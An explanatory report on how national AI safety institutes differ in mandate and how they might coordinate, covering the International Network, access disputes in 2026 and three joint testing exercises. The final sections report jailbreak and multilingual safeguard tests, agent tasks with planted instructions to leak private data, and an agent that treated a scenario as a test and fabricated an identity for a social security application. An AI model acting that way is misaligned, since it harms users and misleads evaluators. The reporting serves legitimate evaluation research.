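# Coordinating national AI safety institutes when their mandates and priorities differ

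## What are national AI safety institutes, and what would coordinating them mean?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed in 2024. The term also covers bodies without "safety institute" in their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the European Union takes part through its AI Office.

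Each institute answers to its own government, which sets its budget, legal powers and priorities. But the institutes mostly study the same AI models, because a small number of companies build the most capable ones and sell them worldwide. Since 2024, nine countries and the EU have belonged to a common body, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or "the Network"). Its members have so far published three joint tests and one guidance document. Coordinating the institutes would mean that they also rely on each other's results, split up the work, and perhaps pay for some of it together.

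### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese bodies. All three were technical government institutions that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and also included research, standards and international cooperation. Unlike them, the EU's AI Office also regulates the European market. In 2026 the British institute was still "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, as it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*.

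For example, Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated cyber capabilities, such as hacking, to find out how far the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trail the best closed models, which run only on their developers' servers.

An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. It needs nobody's permission to test the open-weight models in this comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it can use a closed model once the model is on sale, as any customer can. Testing a closed model before release requires pre-deployment access, which only the developer can grant. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model for testing. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the institutes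 to the American agency that crash-tests cars. The comparison is a bit generous, since that agency can always buy the cars it tests.

Next the evaluators have to decide exactly what to measure. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's guidance document, sets out the steps. "Cyber capability" is too vague to test, so it needs a working definition, and if it has several components, the evaluators should measure them separately. Then they choose the tests, bearing in mind that a test every model passes cannot show how the models differ, and that questions leaked into a model's training data will inflate its score.

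Evaluators then set the protocol, which covers which questions to include, how to word the prompts, and how to score the answers. They must score every model the same way, but they can vary the prompts. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, they try different prompts and settings to bring out its best performance, because a poorly suited prompt will hide some of its ability. This step is known as capability elicitation, and evaluators record each change and its effect. They underestimate the model if they do too little of this, but if they tailor too much to one test, the score no longer indicates how the model performs outside it. Finally, they run the evaluation, keep logs, and check the test itself for faults before interpreting the scores.

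The British institute reported that the two open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This suggests that a dangerous ability in a closed model may be available in a freely downloadable one about half a year later. But every choice the institute made in measuring the gap could have changed the estimate, so a second institute that wanted to use it would need the method as well as the result.

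### How the Network came about

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding, and said those steps "may include" sharing information about models and creating evaluations together. The British government went further than the signed text in its press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), and said the nations would "align their work on research, standards and testing".

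The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but took part only through the EU, while Kenya was new. The United States became the first chair. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote in a fact sheet on the launch (2024) that one aim was to "minimize duplication of resources".

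A year later the emphasis had shifted. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would take its present name, which omits the word "safety". Britain became Network Coordinator. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on about testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presented the list as largely a reflection of CAISI's work, and added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

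The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, having just finished the guidance document. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. The same ten members were still listed. Governments outside the Network have also begun to notice it. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions a role it could play in making test results comparable.

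### What the Network lacks

The Network has no treaty behind it, and the Seoul Statement does not oblige anyone to run tests, share results or contribute money. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written shortly before the San Francisco meeting, found no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it more accurate to call the Network a gathering of entities than an entity. They saw some advantage in this informality, because members could still shape the structure and a more formal one would force awkward decisions about whom to leave out. On balance, they wanted more structure, in the form of a small secretariat paid for with some joint funding. It would have permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes and rotating places for others. *Safer together*, an essay on the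 OECD's AI policy site, also argues for a secretariat.

Two years on, the British coordinating role is the closest thing to one. The UK government's announcement of the role mentions no separate staff, no budget and no authority over the other members. The role looks more like one institute volunteering to organise meetings and get documents written.

Nor does the Network have a common budget, though one of its first announcements can be mistaken for one. At San Francisco the members presented "more than $11 million" for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud. NIST listed where the money would come from:

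| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one fiscal year |
| Australia, through its national science agency | $1.42 million a year |
| South Korea, through its own institute's programme | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund (AI developers and philanthropies) | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

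These add up to about $11.3 million, counting one year of the Australian and Korean money. More than a third comes from private funders. The American share was for work in countries that receive US aid, and only part of it concerned synthetic content. So the members agreed on a list of research topics, but each funder decided how to spend its own money.

### Four degrees of coordination

People use "coordination" for several rather different things, and some of them ask much more of a government than others.

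Exchanging information is the least demanding form of coordination. Each institute does its own work and tells the others about it. In the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promised regular exchanges on what the newest models can do and how to test them, with intelligence channels for the sensitive parts. They agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

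Agreeing on methods means that institutes test separately but in the same way, so their results are comparable. The Network's guidance is an attempt at this, but it covers only automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people do harmful things. It also does not cover how to interpret the results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the score is alarming.

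Dividing tasks is a bigger step, because when one institute does a piece of work, the others don't do it themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents in 2025 that divided the work this way. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya running the models, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have repeated the test alone. Dividing the work saves effort, but it can leave a member dependent on those equipped to run the tests.

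Pooling money, which the Network has never tried, means governments pay into one budget and decide jointly how to spend it. Ministers then have to accept that some of their country's money may pay for work abroad.

The four don't have to come in this order, and a member can take part in one and stay out of another. This helps with a disagreement about how active the Network still is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, calls its coordinating function "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. But CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025 and contributed to the list of agreed practices it produced. The United States probably gave up a shared task but kept working on shared methods. That is a loss, though a smaller one than "nominal" suggests.

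### Duplication, replication, free-riding and joint calls

Duplication is two bodies doing the same work and learning no more than one would have alone. An example would be institutes in Paris and Tokyo each running the same public test on the same model with the same settings, with neither hearing of the other's result.

Replication is repeating work to check its result. If the Tokyo institute had rerun the Paris method to see whether the score held up, the computing bill would have been the same, but the second run would have given some confidence in the first. Replication requires the first institute to publish enough detail for others to repeat its work. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists, among the points the Network's members agree on, that evaluations should be "transparent and, in principle, repeatable".

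A government free-rides when it benefits from work that others pay for and contributes less than it otherwise would. For example, it might cut its own testing budget because it can read the British reports for free. A government that could never have afforded an institute isn't free-riding when it reads the same reports, because doing so adds nothing to the others' expenses and doesn't reduce what it would have contributed.

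In a joint call, funders from several countries pay for a single competition for research grants. For example, Canada and South Korea could invite proposals on how to test AI agents, have one panel rank all the proposals, and fund the best. The six funders that made the synthetic-content pledges shared a list of topics but announced no common competition, so the pledges were not a joint call.

### Why compare the institutes with European research policy?

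The Network is two years old and has little experience of its own to learn from, but European research funding offers a similar case. Most public money for research in Europe comes from national budgets, and since the early 2000s EU countries have tried to coordinate the programmes they each fund.

The resemblance is fairly close. Separate ministries control the money, and each has to justify its spending at home. Their countries share problems such as dementia and the state of the oceans, and without some agreement several of them are likely to fund much the same projects. If the institutes pooled their funds, an AI minister would be in the same position as a research minister who has to explain why national money went to a laboratory abroad. Europe has also tried several ways of sharing out the money, so it is possible to look at what each one cost.

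The comparison is weaker in other respects. Research grants usually go to scientists who want to publish, whereas institutes often test confidential commercial products, and the results may describe how to carry out an attack. Adan, Guest and Araujo pointed out that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results. An institute that shares results can therefore lose access to models, and grant programmes rarely face a similar risk.

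The EU also has its own money, which it can add to countries' contributions to reward them for joining, as well as a permanent staff and binding law. The Network has none of these. A scheme that worked with EU money might well not work for the institutes, but one that failed even with that money is a serious warning.

Grant competitions can also be slow. Getting from the announcement to the first payment can easily take longer than the four to seven months that open models may need to catch up with closed ones. European experience is therefore likely to be more useful for slow work, such as developing new tests, than for deciding who examines a model that comes out next month.

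## How far do the institutes' mandates and priorities differ?

The members of the Network differ most in what they can make a developer do. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, while the British and American institutes can only request access. The members also differ in the subjects they work on, their funding, and how closely their governments tie them to industrial policy.

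The table covers the seven members that Araujo and colleagues compared in 2024. The funding figures, also from that comparison, cover different periods, so they indicate rough scale but can't be used to rank the members.

| Member | Main work | Power over developers | Funding as of 2024 | Access to unreleased models | Duty to publish test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Security risks of advanced AI | None | £100 million until 2030 | Yes, if the developer consents | None known |
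| United States | Security testing, voluntary standards | None of its own | $10 million for 2024/25 | Yes, by agreement with developers | None known |
| European Union | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | Can demand access and impose fines | €46.5 million to set up | Unclear | Only a list of the riskiest models |
| Singapore | Research | None known | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Unclear | None known |
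| Japan | Evaluations, standards | None | No clear figure | Unclear | None known |
| Canada | Evaluations | None known | C$50 million | Unclear | None known |
| France | Research, innovation, evaluations | None known | No clear figure | Unclear | None known |

The comparison did not cover Australia, Kenya or South Korea. Australia now has an institute, and the UK government has announced an agreement between the Australian and British institutes.

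Institutes mostly decide what to publish. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to list the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk, but not to release its test results. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, points out that a company can cite a government's tests in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded. An institute in Tokyo might therefore know that the British had tested a model but not know the results.

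### The United Kingdom: security testing by consent

The British institute is a research organisation inside the science and technology ministry. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the institute works with the national security community, and he also linked its work to economic growth.

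The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say it relies on developers' goodwill and only legislation could change this. Goodwill was enough for almost three years. In April 2026 the institute evaluated Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from this work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

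The British institute had deeper access than a customer. Anthropic offers its strongest models in two configurations, described for version 5.1 in its *System Card* (2026). Fable, which anyone can use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, available only to vetted users. When the British institute tested the previous version, Mythos 5, for hacking ability, Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A tester who has only Fable can learn how well the safeguards work, but will struggle to find out what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

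Depending on developers' consent has a drawback even when they cooperate. Wählisch argues that an institute may endanger its future access if it criticises a provider too forcefully. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an institute had ever softened a finding for this reason, since it chooses what to publish.

The institute also advises the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Its directors wrote to him in November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle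 set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The institute has been slower to respond to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute in September that it had still not confirmed a meeting the committee requested almost two months earlier, in July. That is only one request, but an institute that answers mainly to ministers will tend to study what ministers want to know.

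### The United States: standards, innovation and national interest

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. According to NIST, Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. Wählisch says the revised mission gives more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

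The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in the same year, but both kept security testing, so the two institutes still have a lot of work in common. They differ more clearly in what their governments want from international cooperation. NIST says CAISI's part in the Network is aimed at practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A British or Japanese institute can agree with CAISI on how to score a test without accepting those aims, but it should expect CAISI to favour methods that suit American companies.

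CAISI, like the British institute, depends on agreements with developers. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated terms for the first two companies.

But these agreements are a poor guide to how much influence the US government has over developers. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, can restrict exports of a model, and the White House can privately pressure a company. CAISI cannot decide whether a foreign institute may test an American model, so other members can lose access because of a decision made elsewhere in the US government, even if they have excellent relations with CAISI's staff.

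### The European Union: a regulator that also tests

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act allows it to request documents from a developer, evaluate the developer's models, and demand technical access for those evaluations, including access to source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers.

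The EU AI Office also does the work of an AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had an AI safety unit, had opened a technical dialogue with the American institute, and represented the EU at meetings of these institutes.

The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it is unclear whether the EU AI Office could demand access to a model that a developer had kept out of Europe. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Europeans could buy only Fable 5.1. The office could argue that its powers also cover the model without the extra safeguards, and Anthropic could answer that it never offered that version in Europe. The office has not yet tried to get such access, so its legal power over the strongest models is partly untested.

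### Singapore: a research centre with a second job

In 2024 Singapore named its Digital Trust Centre, a research body it had funded since 2022, as its AI safety institute rather than creating a new agency. Araujo and colleagues list research as the centre's only main activity and could not yet tell whether it had become the same sort of body as the first three institutes.

Singapore still co-led the 2025 joint test of AI agents, so a member can lead without regulatory power or a privileged relationship with developers, at least when the exercise uses models that everyone can get. Singapore's approach of adding the task to an existing laboratory also suits a government that would rather not compete for scarce specialists to staff a new one. The drawback is that the centre's role in domestic policy is less clear, and nothing suggests that it could require a developer to fix a problem it had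 found.

### Germany's institute and the dispute over its remit

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute. Public worry about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system had helped bring the issue to wider attention. According to Wählisch, the institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with foreign partners on common standards.

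The more important argument is about what the institute should study. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to research only the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, and to have no regulatory role. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to study ethics, privacy and human oversight too, along with how employers, hospitals, public services and the police use AI.

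A narrow remit would give Germany a body much like the British one, and the two could start working together quickly. A small staff would also get further on one hard subject than on eight. But Araujo and colleagues record complaints from critics that the first institutes specialise too much and neglect fairness and bias. A broad remit would answer those complaints, and it could add something the Network lacks if Germany studied harms that the British institute has set aside. It would also risk duplicating the work of German regulators and sector authorities, which already deal with many of these subjects.

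Germany has to decide what happens after its researchers find a serious danger. Wählisch asks which authority could make a company fix the problem, and when the institute would have to involve Germany's information-security and network agencies or the EU's AI Office. A duty to report serious findings to the AI Office would also matter to foreign partners, because a company might then treat a test in Germany as the first step of an EU investigation.

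The EU now represents Germany in the Network. If the new institute also joined, the other members would have two counterparts for Germany, one of them a regulator.

### How Britain lost and regained access in autumn 2026

In June, the US government had already barred foreign users from two American models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through export restrictions. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, traces the ban to Commerce Department worries that people could bypass the models' safeguards. The government later lifted the ban.

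The same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. By July the administration was also deciding which organisations could have early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models, according to CNBC's sources, cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House said participation was voluntary.

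On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, announcing that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the British institute before release, the first time this had happened. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

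Anthropic did give METR, a private American evaluator, access to the model for ten business days before the release (METR, 2026). METR was assessing how well the model could do AI research, so its work was no substitute for a British test of hacking ability. But METR's access shows that the company could arrange outside testing in the time available.

The British government did not complain in public. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". When Ed Davey, an opposition leader, raised the newspaper's report in the House of Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

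On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior US official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

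Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official said the government wanted to be sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that these were "American companies" and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

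The security argument is partly reasonable. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the US government has reason to repair its own systems before more people get access to it. It is less clear why access for a close ally's testing institute would be dangerous in the meantime, or why the two institutes couldn't test at the same time.

The claim about standing policy is also hard to reconcile with Jones's report that the British institute tested OpenAI's Astra model in the first week of September, the week of its release. American testers may have already finished testing Astra, or the government may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

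On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. Trump's representatives did not immediately comment (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), and the American reason for the change remains unknown.

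Some basic facts are therefore still uncertain. Politico described a request, but Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. Neither government has published the text. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report. If it did so at the government's request, as Politico's account implies, the interruption lasted about 40 days.

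### Did the other members have the strongest models?

Institutes outside the United States almost certainly could not use Mythos 5.1 at launch, because Anthropic said that only American organisations could. This excluded the British institute, the EU AI Office, and the institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere. The export restrictions in June had the same effect on Mythos 5, since they applied to foreigners in general.

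Much less is documented about other models. Press reports on the September request and the October reversal discuss only the British institute. This may be because it was the only foreign member with regular pre-deployment access, and so the only one with much to lose. Kendall's remark in April about other countries wanting to learn from the British tests fits this explanation. Alternatively, other institutes may have arrangements that no one has reported. The first explanation looks more likely for most members on present evidence.

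If so, the British institute has been the main public tester outside the United States from which other governments could learn about an American model. They no longer have that source when the institute loses access.

### Which differences get in the way of cooperation?

Differences in what the institutes study do little harm and can be useful. If Britain studies cyberattacks and a German institute with a broad mandate studies AI in hiring, each saves the other some work. They need only tell each other what they are doing and describe their methods well enough for the other to use. The 2025 name changes also do little harm, because CAISI and the British institute can still compare hacking tests while their ministers disagree about regulation. Problems arise if a change of government leads an institute to drop a subject that others were relying on it to study. Wählisch recommends stable funding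 and openness about research priorities to protect against this, and both would at least give partners some warning.

It is harder for a regulator and an adviser to work together. A developer that voluntarily lets the British institute test a model runs little legal risk. But if the results reached the AI Office, they might become evidence in a case that ended with a fine. The developer could respond by giving the British institute less, or by insisting that it share nothing with the AI Office. The AI Office can hardly promise to ignore evidence of a serious breach. These problems are manageable, since the two can still work together on test design and on models already on sale, but they get worse if more members become regulators. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation in Britain grow.

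One government's control over another's access is different because it can stop a test altogether. The autumn restriction did so even though the institutes themselves had no quarrel. It also affected Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. Butcher lists it among the developers whose models Britain regained access to.

A British law requiring developers to submit models would help if a company were merely reluctant, but not much if the United States banned the export, because the company would then have to break one country's law or keep its product out of Britain. Alliances among countries without leading developers would also be of limited help. Kendall wants Britain to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but none of them can supply an unreleased American model.

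Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the British institute should put more effort into work that doesn't depend on early access, such as setting requirements for private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. The institutes could also keep working together on open-weight models. The pre-release review that the White House was preparing in August covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). But open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so the institutes would be studying dangers that closed models had already introduced.

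## What happened when the institutes tested the same models together?

The Network's three joint tests date from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They mostly used open-weight models, so the institutes avoided an access dispute like Britain's in autumn 2026. Each time, the members said they cared more about comparing methods than about the models' scores. The tests are therefore fairly good evidence about whether public bodies in different countries can get the same answer to the same question, but weak evidence about how dangerous any model was.

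### The November 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first test in the weeks before the Network's San Francisco meeting to find out whether they would get the same scores. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. One consisted of school mathematics problems, one tested reading comprehension, and one covered fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to reveal much about a good model, but that hardly mattered for comparing the institutes' scores.

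On the mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes even used the same eight examples. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

When a model reasons step by step, the grading software has to find the final answer in its working. A model that can solve the problem gets no mark if the software picks out the wrong number or the model reaches a length limit before it finishes. The three institutes shared their code and logs, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted answers and how much the model could write. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

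| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension | How the institute set up the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The British and American margins of error still don't overlap, so a small difference probably remained, and the institutes did not explain it. They had closed most of the gap, but only because they had each other's code and outputs, since the three percentages alone could not have shown that Singapore's was the faulty one.

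The reading scores were further apart, and there the institutes reported no fault to fix. The benchmark, SQuAD2.0, gives the model a passage and a question, and sometimes the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should decline. The score, known as F1, combines precision (P), the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the correct one, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

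F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "It was Paris", recall is 1 but precision is 1/3, so the F1 score is 0.5. A wordy answer can therefore lower a model's score, and an instruction to answer briefly might prevent this.

The three institutes had deliberately written different prompts to see how much prompting affected the scores. The American team let the model reason step by step, gave it more prescriptive instructions, and spent extra time improving the prompts for this benchmark. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American team's test than in the British team's. Because the Americans changed several things at once, the scores don't show which change helped most.

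A government that wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model would prefer the American score, and one interested in ordinary use might prefer the British score, so neither is the correct one. The institutes therefore reported a range of scores across the different prompting strategies. Sharing code let them correct an error in the mathematics test, but in the reading test it could only show where their choices had differed.

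The US institute ran the multilingual benchmark alone. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had written all its examples of reasoning in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in other languages. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### February 2025: do safeguards work in other languages?

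The second exercise addressed the language problem. Singapore and Japan led its main strand, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) contains the full results.

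The institutes translated 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. A third language model graded each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people who knew the language graded the replies too. Where the two grades differed, the institutes used the human grade.

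On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other.

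The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages. In its early summary, the Network attributed the disagreements mainly to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures fit that explanation poorly, since Japanese had the most disagreement and Kiswahili had some of the least. The institutes also didn't use the same prompts in every language. The Canadian institute, for example, used no jailbreaking prompts in Cantonese, and jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in the non-English languages where the institutes tested it.

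Most often, the automated grader had accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user asked about DNA testing a lock of a named man's hair. The model suggested consulting a professional but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The automated grader accepted this because of the warning, while the human grader thought the reply encouraged the test.

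The correct grade for some prompts also depended on the country. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese replies from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to tempt the model into infringing copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Institutes in different countries could therefore give the same reply different grades and both be correct.

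These results are only indicative, because they come from one run per language and most languages had few human graders. But the members found weak points in their method and changed several of them for the next exercise.

The February exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, led by the UK. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. It ran each Cybench task ten times in English and ten times in Korean, and the French benchmark ten times. Japan compared results on Cybench in Japanese and English. The summary gives no success rates, so this strand is useful mainly for showing how the members worked. They agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Inspect,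 a British testing tool, which they said made reviewing the results quicker than in the pilot.

### July 2025: testing agents

The third exercise, on AI agents, had nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK again led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both strands.

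In Singapore's strand, the agent received a task and simulated tools for actions such as sending email or transferring money. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data elsewhere. Other innocent requests contained a trap, such as a batch of tweets to post, one of which included a password.

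The human graders gave these pass rates. Four languages have their own row, and the averages and ranges also cover Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

| Language | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.1% | 24.4% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| Average | about 46% | about 23% |
| Lowest to highest | 33% to 57% | 14% to 35% |

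An agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools, so the 54% figure for Model A is not the rate at which it behaved dangerously. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian team found that the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi and often completed only part of the harmful tasks they started. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

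The simulation was a weakness of the tests because in at least seven English runs, the agent's output showed that it was treating the situation as a test. One agent made up an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly". It might have refused if the application had looked real, so the result is hard to generalize to real use.

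Two language models served as automated graders this time. One disagreed with people 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language, and the other 23% to 41%. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. The graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than people. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as innocent.

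Agents' actions are probably harder to grade than chatbot replies, but that may not explain all of the increase in disagreement since February. After feedback on the February exercise, Singapore kept the automated verdicts off the human graders' sheet so that the verdicts wouldn't influence them. Some of the earlier agreement may have come from graders following the automated verdicts.

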